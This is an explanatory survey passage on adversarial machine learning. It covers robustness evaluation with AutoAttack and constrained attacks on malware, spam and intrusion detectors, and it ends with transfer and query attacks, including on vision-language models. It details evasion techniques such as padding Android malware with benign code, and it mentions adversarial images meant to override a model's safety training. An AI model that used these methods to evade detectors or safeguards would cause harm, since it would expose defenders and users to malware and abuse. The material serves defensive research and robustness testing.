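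Two of the four are versions of *Auto-PGD* (APGD), which sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, the loss rose on only every other step once the cycle began, so this rule would halve the step size. Once the step size had been halved twice, to 0.01, the attack could move the second pixel from 0.46 to its peak at 0.47.

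Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than changing the step size did. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over 43 models trained to withstand L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, the average was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. With a new loss, APGD lowered it to 48.5%.

Cross-entropy can make an attack fail in two ways. First, multiplying every logit by the same positive number can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, even though it never changes the network's answer. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the correct class has a probability of 0.67, and the loss has a useful gradient. With logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero.

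The second problem arises even when the gradient is usable. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of the same image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and no other class exceeds 20%, so the network still answers correctly. In the second, the correct class has 35% but another class has 57%, so the network answers wrongly. Only the second is an adversarial example, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, 1.20 against 1.06, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would favour the version that doesn't fool the network. In the paper's tests, this problem affected between 1.5% and 3% of images, and no number of restarts would fix it.

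The new loss, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), deals with the problem of scale. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, it is

DLR = −(z_y − z₂)/(z_y − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₂ and z₃ are the second and third highest. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do logits of 2,000, 1,000 and 0. The loss reaches zero when the runner-up draws level and becomes positive once it leads. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

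An attack's success can depend heavily on which loss it uses. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. APGD reduced that to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 41.2% with the targeted ratio loss.

The other two attacks are deliberately different. FAB looks for the nearest adversarial example, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, by treating the boundary between two classes as locally flat. Square Attack uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help. AutoAttack counts an image towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. For one defence in the study, the first two attacks left 40.0% and 32.3% of images correctly classified, Square Attack left 20.4%, and FAB left 79.3%, which did not lower the accuracy. Together the four left 18.5%, so even Square Attack alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about two points.

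### How far published robustness had been overstated

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original paper reported. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 points for 8 of those. Most of the others lost between two and six points. The largest drop was on handwritten digits, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

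The exception was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a test with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack produced almost the same result with far less computation, which suggests that both the original test and AutoAttack are reliable.

Randomised defences need a different procedure because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out the FAB attack, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine evaluations, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

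These results also test the conjecture that PGD is about as strong as a gradient attack can be. The accuracy of Mądry's own CIFAR-10 model under attack fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, so PGD had estimated that model's robustness fairly well. It estimated the robustness of some other defences very badly. One model was 89.5% accurate against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% accurate against the targeted ratio loss. PGD seems reliable for networks whose gradients are informative, but high accuracy against PGD does not by itself show that a network is one of them.

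Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It applies the same four attacks to every model, so testing a defence with an unusual design may still require an attack built for it.

### Choosing an attack

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, divides them into those that keep the change within a fixed budget and those that minimise it. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly. For a minimum-change attack, they often report the median distance, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. The distances from one minimum-change run also give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each.

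| Attack | Question | Cost per image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Does one full-size step within ε succeed? | 1 gradient | Overshoots where the loss curves |
| PGD | Does any example exist within ε? | Often 100 to 1,000 gradients per start | Badly chosen step size; cross-entropy flat or misleading |
| Carlini–Wagner | How near is the closest example? | Up to 200,000 steps per target as first tested | Stops at a local minimum and overstates the distance |
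| AutoAttack | Does any example exist within ε? | About 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | Unusual defences that need a tailored attack |

Minimum-change attacks are more useful for comparing models, because two models with the same accuracy at one budget may differ a great deal at another.

### What has improved since AutoAttack

Most of the progress has been in speed. AutoAttack is slow on large networks, and Liu and colleagues needed 112 hours on a single graphics card to run it on one ImageNet model. Some researchers therefore run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images. A weaker attack can only make a model look more robust, so results from reduced versions are not directly comparable with those from the full attack.

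Liu and colleagues' own method, SDM, took 3 hours on the same model and succeeded on 70.3% of images, against 70.5% for AutoAttack. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then in later stages lowers the second-highest probability, the third-highest and so on, so that one wrong class gains enough probability to overtake the correct one. On smaller images, its success rate averaged 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points.

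Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, got a similar result with a simpler loss, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. Their attack came close to AutoAttack's results in 3% of the time. When they combined it with targeted APGD, robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, and the attack took a quarter of the time.

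Both methods use probabilities, which Carlini and Wagner had found inferior to logits because no constant c could balance probabilities against distance. The two findings are compatible because an attack with a fixed budget has no such constant. Such an attack also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless the computer rounds it to zero.

Gains over AutoAttack have been small. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks against the ten leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The combination lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.18 points more than AutoAttack did on nine of the models, and by 0.99 points more on the tenth. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that an extended version of AutoAttack raised the success rate on one model by only 0.08% while using more than five times the computation.

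The 17 attacks all follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A mathematical guarantee is a more independent check, but it is available for only a few models. One of the digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested has a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no attack within the same budget could lower that figure by more than 0.64 points.

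Attacks have more room for improvement when the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount, which is called an L0 budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack of this kind with an existing ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the new attack fooled the models in 455 cases that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble fooled them in 263 that the new attack missed. Either attack alone would therefore overstate the models' robustness, so it is better to test a defence with both.

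An attack's measured strength also depends on the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that APGD was close to the best attack available when run from its original code, but far weaker in the version supplied by ART, a widely used library. Such differences make surprising comparisons between attacks hard to interpret. For example, Doldo and colleagues concluded that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, partly because one CIFAR-10 model kept 69.4% accuracy against APGD but only 62.0% against PGD. Croce and Hein had used APGD to bring the same model down to 61.7%, at the same budget and with a fifth as many steps, so the weaker APGD result probably came from how the attack was run.

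## Attacks on files, network traffic and text, where not every change is allowed

An attacker can change any pixel of an image independently, and the result is still an image. Programs, network connections and emails allow far less freedom. A filter usually works on a list of numbers computed from the object, and the attacks described so far alter that list. The attacker must then produce a real object that yields the altered numbers, and such an object may not exist.

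*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the lists of numbers the *feature space* and the real objects the *problem space*. A *feature mapping* φ turns an object z into its features, φ(z) = x. For images, the mapping is differentiable, so the attacker can carry the gradient back to the pixels. For software, it is usually neither differentiable nor invertible. A small edit to a program changes a keyword count by a whole unit or leaves it unchanged, and nobody can reconstruct a program from its counts.

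In an invented example, a document filter computes a score from the counts of four kinds of item, and a file passes if its score is below zero. One malicious file scores 0.7. Because the filter is linear, the gradient gives the exact change in score from each extra item.

| Item | Count | Gradient | Change that lowers the score | Can the attacker make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 2 | +1.2 | Remove | No, the malicious part needs both |
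| Pages | 3 | −0.8 | Add | Yes, but each page needs its own stream |
| Fonts | 4 | −0.5 | Add | Yes |
| Streams | 5 | +0.5 | Remove | No, they hold existing content |

Subtracting half the gradient from the file's counts gives 1.4 scripts, 3.4 pages, 4.25 fonts and 4.75 streams. These counts score −0.59 and would pass, but a document can't contain 1.4 scripts. Keeping both scripts and rounding the other counts gives the original file again, which scores 0.7.

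Adding one page looks better, since it should lower the score by 0.8, to −0.1. But the page needs a stream, which adds 0.5, so the file scores 0.4 and the filter blocks it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes *side-effect features*. They are hard to calculate in advance because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. In this example, adding fonts has no side effects, and adding two lowers the score to −0.3.

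Some changes work against the attacker even when no side effects are involved. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) used explanation methods to estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's answer in successful attacks on malware and image classifiers. On average, 36% of the changes pushed the model towards the correct answer. This figure depends on the explanation methods, which fit a simple model around each input, but it suggests that many attacks change more than they need to.

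### Four conditions on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for an attack on real objects. The first is that its changes are *available*, meaning the attacker can make them automatically. In the example, adding fonts is available but removing scripts isn't.

The changes must also *preserve meaning*. For example, malware must still cause harm, and a spam message must still contain its offer. No general procedure can determine whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition through tests that both the original and the altered object must pass.

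A third condition, *plausibility*, is that a person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it. This matters much more for an email than for a network packet.

Finally, the changes must *resist preprocessing*, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. One earlier attack disguised Android malware by adding entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The malware still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by deleting permissions that the app's code never used.

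These conditions determine what a test on features alone can show. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. Such a change guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values, which is roughly true of pixels and rarely true of programs. A successful attack on a feature list therefore shows that a real attack might exist, but confirming it requires building the object.

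### Finding a change that is permitted

The simplest approach is to allow only additions, as the 2013 PDF experiment did. According to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018), an attack that could add features to Android malware but never remove them succeeded in 50% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. The attack changed only lists of features, and nobody built the corresponding apps.

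Pierazzi and colleagues built actual Android apps to evade malware detectors. Their main target was DREBIN, a linear SVM whose features record which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so attackers must change more features. Their method adds code from benign apps without changing the malicious app's behaviour. They first estimated which features each piece of code would add, including side effects, then chose the pieces that lowered the score the most until the app passed.

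The data consisted of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN had detected 5,330 malicious apps in the test set, and the hardened version had detected 4,108. Every app that the researchers managed to modify got past both versions, but this result excludes apps on which the code-insertion software crashed. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds. The researchers designed the insertions so that they would not affect what the app did, and checked that the altered apps installed and started, but they could not test every function.

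Evading the hardened filter required adding more features to an app than evading the ordinary one, but the two sets of finished apps differed little in size and other statistics. The number of changed features therefore overstated how much harder the defence made the attack.

Another approach is to run an ordinary gradient attack and then *project* the result onto the nearest valid object. Projection after the first small step undid the whole attack on the invented document. A step eight times as large leads to −2.8 scripts, 6.2 pages, 6 fonts and 3 streams. The nearest valid document by straight-line distance has 2 scripts, 4 pages, 6 fonts and 6 streams, since the new page needs a stream, and it scores −0.6. The attack still works after projection because the larger step went far enough past the threshold that projection did not bring the document back across it.

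An attacker can also search without gradients, by making random permitted edits and building on those that help. This is necessary against filters made of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Anderson and colleagues describe one such search on PDF files, which produced nearly 17,000 evasive variants from 500 malicious files and got past both target filters every time. The search ran each variant in an isolated environment to check that the malicious behaviour had survived, which took a lot of computation.

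Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose edits to Windows files when the filter's only output was "malicious" or "benign". Their success rates were much lower. Against one filter, 12% of altered ransomware files got through. This fell to 8% after the researchers retrained the filter on files that had evaded detection earlier. They chose edits meant to preserve a file's function, but they report that this was hard to guarantee in practice.

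### Estimating the effect of a new word

Text classifiers usually represent each word as a vector of numbers, its *embedding*. The attacker can calculate a gradient for these numbers, but a small step along the gradient almost never leads to the vector of another word, so the attacker has to replace one word with another.

The gradient can still help to choose the jump. If g is the gradient with respect to the current word's vector, e_a, then replacing it with a word whose vector is e_b changes the score by approximately

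g · (e_b − e_a).

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for characters and words. It represents each character as a *one-hot* vector, which has a 1 in that character's place in the alphabet and a 0 everywhere else. Swapping one character for another moves the 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient component for the new character minus the component for the old one. A single gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap. Finding the exact effect of every swap in a 150-character message with a 70-character alphabet would require running the classifier 150 × 69 = 10,350 times.

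The gradient gives only a rough estimate of a word swap's effect, because it describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. For example, an invented spam filter blocks messages that score zero or more. With the rest of the message fixed, the score is u² − 2v + 2, where (u, v) is the vector of one word. If that word is "free", with vector (2, 1), the message scores 4 and the gradient is (4, −2).

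| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | Actual change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complimentary | (1.5, 1.5) | −3 | −2.75 | 1.25 |
| included | (0, 1.5) | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| gratis | (−2.5, 1) | −18 | +2.25 | 6.25 |

The estimate is good for the nearest word and worse for more distant ones. An attacker who relied on it would choose "gratis" and make the message look more like spam. Attackers usually avoid this by using the estimates to shortlist candidates, then running the filter only on those. Each swap also changes the gradient for the next, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recalculated the gradient after every change and kept the ten most promising sequences of edits.

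Even a one-character edit can greatly change how a classifier represents a word. One classifier built a vector for each word from its characters. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest neighbour of the new vector was "moral", and when "Alps" was changed to "llps", it was "lips".

The classifier sorted news stories into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The changes affected people much less, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

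Swapping whole words was far harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, leaving common function words unchanged and requiring each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

A spammer has more freedom than this. The message has to convey its offer, but it can also contain unrelated material. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an early study in which adding a fairly small number of easily found "good words" could get about half of all blocked spam past a filter. A more recent attack runs PGD on an email's word-frequency features, then changes the email's words to approximate the result.

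*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compares attacks on two networks, one trained to read handwritten digits and the other to detect spam text messages. Both were almost 99% accurate on unmodified inputs. PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.30 cut the digit network's accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41%, but altering spam messages never changed the other network's label from "spam" to "legitimate".

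However, PGD adapted every change to the network, while the text test applied the same fixed edits to a handful of messages, replacing a few characters and adding extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. The text test used no gradients and did not search for edits that worked. One spam message that the filter had missed became easy to detect after the character changes. Hummel and colleagues therefore call the text experiment a controlled test of robustness and do not claim that such filters are secure.

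The edited messages were real text that someone could send, so the result was probably due to the attack being weak. Hotoğlu and colleagues describe another experiment in which an attack, also without access to gradients, identified the most important words and then misspelled them. This reduced a neural spam filter's accuracy from 99% to 40%. The models and data were different, but where the changes are made evidently matters a great deal.

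### A malware defence tested with and without gradients

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) tests a defence for a neural network that classifies Windows programs from 2,381 features. The defence runs the network ten times, randomly switching off some of its units, to estimate how uncertain the answer is. When uncertainty is high, it rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier that uses rawer properties of the file. The defence reduced the average success rate of gradient attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%.

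| Attack | Uses gradients | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD | Yes | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| APGD | Yes | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| PGD with file-format limits | Yes | 74.8% | 35.0% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | Yes | – | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | No | – | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | No | – | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that the lower success of the gradient-free attacks rules out gradient masking. This is weak evidence against masking, because those attacks had at most 5,000 queries to search thousands of features. If they had done better than the other attacks, that would have been a clear warning of masking.

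Other figures suggest that the gradient attacks were weak. The adapted attack took account of the rounding and the randomness, so it should have succeeded at least as often as plain PGD, but it succeeded less often. APGD also did worse than PGD, even on the undefended network. The Carlini–Wagner result is the oddest, because that attack normally has no limit on the size of its changes and should almost always succeed against an undefended network. Adding such a limit could explain its 72.6% success rate, and so could poor tuning. Either way, 34.4% is best read as a lower limit on what a good attacker could achieve.

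Most of these attacks also altered feature lists without building files. Of the 2,381 features, 256 record how often each byte value occurs in the file. These frequencies must add up to 1, so an attacker cannot raise one without lowering others. Standard PGD treats them as independent.

A separate test, which Chaudhary and Doppalpudi call functionality-preserving, had an overall success rate of 24.9%. It checked the file's structure, its sections, its table of imported functions and the randomness of its contents. A file could pass all these checks and still not do what the original malware did.

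### Intrusion detectors with no defence

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* claims that a well-chosen neural network needs no defence. The study covers about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect attacks in network traffic. The best had one hidden layer, 30 input features and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. With a budget of 0.5, or half a standard deviation for the numerical features, evasion attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training.

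Part of this advantage is probably real, because an L∞ budget lets an attacker shift the score further when there are more features to alter. But the comparison changes depth, number of features and training method at once, so it doesn't show how a small network with adversarial training would have performed.

The paper attributes the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, in which units that output zero pass no gradient back and so leave the attack less gradient to follow. If that is right, the result is due more to weak attacks than to a robust network. The paper tested only FGSM, PGD and a close variant of PGD, and did not check this explanation with a gradient-free attack. Even when the small network's answer stayed the same, the attacks lowered its confidence considerably, so a somewhat stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

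The altered inputs did not have to correspond to real traffic. The networks represent categories such as the protocol by a set of zeros and ones, and a change of 0.5 can produce a connection that is half one protocol and half another. The paper leaves attacks that respect such limits to future work. Allowing impossible inputs could make the networks look weaker than they are, while the limited choice of attacks could make them look stronger, so the success rates are weak evidence about real intrusions.

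### Do the restrictions protect the defender?

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) offers the best evidence that a domain's rules make classifiers harder to attack. The researchers worked out the rules from data by starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting any that a real example broke. For instance, the rule that TCP flags require the TCP protocol survives if every recorded connection with those flags uses TCP. They then ran PGD against classifiers of network attacks and phishing pages, and up to 82% of the resulting examples broke the rules. When they adjusted the examples to obey the rules, changing no more than a fifth of the features, the classifiers' accuracy rose by as much as 34%.

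Their scoring favoured the defender somewhat, because it counted any example that still broke a rule after projection as correctly classified. This assumes that the defender checks the rules, which can mean rejecting genuine records too. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected 1.7% of the genuine network records in the test set.

Much of the apparent protection came from using PGD, an attack designed for images. PGD changes nearly every feature a little, so it breaks many rules at once. Sheatsley and colleagues designed another attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and almost all of them could be projected onto valid ones.

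A year earlier, much of the same group had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) built the rules into the attack. When the attack switched a connection to a service that requires TCP, it also changed the protocol to TCP and set the features of other protocols to zero. More than 95% of attempts to pass off malicious traffic as benign succeeded, and one typical run changed about four of 123 encoded features. The target was a small neural network with ReLU units, so ReLU alone does not prevent an attacker from getting useful gradients.

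The group then limited which features the attacker could control. They used 317 network attacks that the model recognised with high confidence and tried thousands of random subsets of the 41 original features. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five features, it was still just under 50%.

These examples obeyed the rules of the protocol but may not work as attacks. The most common changes were to set the service to IRC, a chat system, and to raise the number of files accessed, because both were typical of benign traffic in the training data. An attack on a web server no longer reaches the server if it is changed into chat traffic. The researchers did not replay any traffic, and they acknowledge that checking whether an attack still works is difficult. Their random selections were meant to answer this objection by showing that an attacker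 can succeed even when most features cannot be changed, whichever ones those are.

The Android experiment is stronger evidence because it produced apps that ran. The attacker couldn't remove anything, but this hardly mattered because they could add as much benign code as necessary. Restrictions seem to help more when they also limit what the attacker can add. In the film reviews, every new word had to fit the sentence and keep its meaning, and the attack nearly always failed.

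A defender can use a *monotonic* classifier, whose score never falls when features are added, so padding malware with benign material doesn't help. Pierazzi and colleagues report that on Windows malware, such classifiers had many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also point out that an attacker could instead start with a benign app and add as little malicious code as possible, but they did not test whether this would get past a monotonic classifier.

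## What the attacker loses without the model: surrogate models and queries

Most of the attacks described so far start from the input gradient. One way to measure how much it helps is to see how well an attacker does without it. That attacker can submit inputs to the target and work from its answers, or run a white-box attack on a surrogate model and send the result to the target.

### Working from the target's scores

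If the target returns its scores, an attacker without the model can estimate the gradient by *finite differences*. The attacker queries the target with one feature raised by a small amount h, then with the same feature lowered by h from its original value. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2h, approximates that feature's component of the gradient. This takes two queries per feature. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 features, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a PGD attack of 100 steps takes 614,400. An attacker who has the weights can compute all 3,072 components with a single forward and backward pass.

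A rougher estimate is much cheaper if the attacker changes all the features at once, in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimator as

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ,

where f is the score, the uᵢ are m random directions and μ is a small step. Each term measures how fast the score rises in one direction, then weights that direction accordingly.

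The invented filter with the score 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 shows why this works. A step of (1, 1) raises the score by 1.5, and multiplying the step by that rise gives (1.5, 1.5). A step of (1, −1) raises the score by 2.5, which gives (2.5, −2.5). The average of these two vectors is (2, −0.5), which is exactly the gradient.

Estimating the gradient from a few directions saves queries when the input is large, because an attack can make progress on a poor estimate. Using two directions for two features saves none. For n features and m directions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + n)), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 50 directions and 3,072 features, it is about 0.13. On a linear score, a step along the estimate therefore gains about 13% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 51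 queries instead of 6,144, so the attacker gains about 15 times as much per query.

Practical attacks use even fewer queries by exploiting regularities in images. Bandit reuses its earlier gradient estimates, because the gradient changes little from one step to the next, and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient component, which is all an L∞ attack needs. Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, confines its random changes to square patches.

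Javeri and colleagues ran all three on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 112 |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 186 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 230 |

On ImageNet photographs, which have about 50 times as many features as CIFAR-10 images, Square Attack succeeded 99.5% of the time and needed 134 queries on average. The type of budget mattered more than image size. Under an L2 budget on CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded 87.8% of the time and needed 466 queries.

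These networks had no defence, and the averages leave out failed attempts. Even so, the loss is modest. An attacker without the gradient needed one or two hundred queries here, while successful PGD runs in the experiments by Doldo and colleagues typically needed about three gradient steps.

### Hiding or falsifying the scores

If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't change that label, so the attacker cannot tell whether they helped. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an input that the target already misclassifies, even if it looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. *Boundary Attack* does this by a random walk along the boundary between the two labels. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes this method as query-inefficient.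 *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that HopSkipJump samples points near the boundary to estimate which way it faces, then uses binary search to get closer to the original.

Each binary search takes several queries. Locating the boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length takes ten, because each query halves the remaining interval. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), label-only attacks need thousands of queries where the best score-based attacks need dozens.

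A provider whose customers need scores can alter them slightly. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the top class but changes the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. It reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%. The mean number of queries per success also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attack now succeeded mostly on easy images.

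They also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet model, and neither did better than plain Square Attack. This is weak evidence, because neither attack suited the defence. One averages the outputs of repeated queries, which doesn't help when the defence always returns the same output for the same input, and the other was designed for a different defence. False scores also can't stop a label-only attack if the labels remain correct. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which multiplies the logits by a random number.

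### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate doesn't need to query the target before submitting the finished input. Using a surrogate made the attack only slightly less effective in the 2013 PDF experiment, but that surrogate had been trained on the target's own labels for similar files. The attack loses more effectiveness when the surrogate and target are image networks with different designs.

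In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They then tested the resulting images on other models, including VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
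|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM repeated for ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF, which looks for flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS, which varies the image and adds random changes | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Repeating FGSM doubled its success on ResNet-50 but made it less effective on the other two models. The extra steps fit the change to peculiarities of ResNet-50, and the remedies resemble those used when a model overfits its training data. One remedy, momentum, adds earlier gradients to the current one to even out the direction. Other methods average the gradient over nearby points, or over resized, shifted and partly masked copies of the image, so that the change doesn't depend on one exact input.

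OPS had an average success rate of 91.2% across the 13 models and defences compared, including ResNet-50 itself. Its lowest rate was 60.9%, against a model trained on adversarial examples. Even that may overstate the attack's effect, because Wang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success, including any the model would have misclassified without the attack. Repeated FGSM, which barely transferred elsewhere, scored 39.7% on the same model.

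### Why adversarial examples transfer

Models that learn similar tasks tend to rely on similar features, and a change that exploits a shared feature can fool all of them. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as a mix of a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate, with the specific part mostly in fine, high-frequency detail. An attack that follows the sign of the whole gradient accumulates both parts.

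*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains more exactly why attacks transfer between models. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions vᵢ overlap. Changing feature i then shifts the choice between classes j and k by an amount proportional to vᵢ · (v_k − v_j). Rotating all the directions by a matrix Q leaves these products unchanged, because QᵀQ = I, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation can have different weights and the same best attack. In the paper's tests, 98% of attacks transferred between models with closely matching geometry, 33% where the match was partial and 5% where the features in the data were uncorrelated.

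Training models on adversarial examples can make them more likely to be fooled by the same inputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that such models rely more on whole objects than on local texture, and that attacks computed on them transfer widely. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained classifiers about as well as OPS did. If so, an attacker's adversarially trained model may still work as a surrogate for a defender's, even when the two models differ.

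*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) provides the best evidence on which similarities matter. The researchers trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images by at most 8/255 per pixel to make detectors accept them as authentic, using a version of AutoAttack and a Carlini–Wagner attack that averaged over small rotations, shifts and noise.

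With full access to the target model, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack each succeeded more than 99% of the time. With an average surrogate, success fell to 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for Carlini–Wagner. Using a surrogate with the target's exact network design raised AutoAttack's success by 22 percentage points, other things being equal. For Carlini–Wagner, shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points) mattered more than network design.

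A determined attacker can do better than the average surrogate suggests. Mamede and colleagues also measured what share of images could fool a target if the attacker had the best result from a whole collection of surrogates. Even after they excluded surrogates with the target's design or its complete training data, the figure was 64.5%. This is an upper bound, because the attacker would have to know which version of each image works. But the collection yields only 60 to 80 versions per image, so an attacker could find out by submitting them one by one. That would take no more queries than Square Attack typically needs, and the attacker would need only the target's labels. Most of the effort would go into training the surrogates.

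The attacker's goal also affects transfer. Making a model give any wrong answer is easier than making it give a chosen one, since a chosen answer requires the surrogate and the target to respond to the change the same way. Images meant to override a model's instructions or safety training transfer unreliably, while images that make it misrecognise their content transfer much more consistently. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to low-level visual representations that different models share.

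### From public image encoders to commercial models

Zhang and colleagues tested misrecognition attacks on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model has an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors and a language model that works from those vectors. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they used several public CLIP encoders, which were trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or embeddings.

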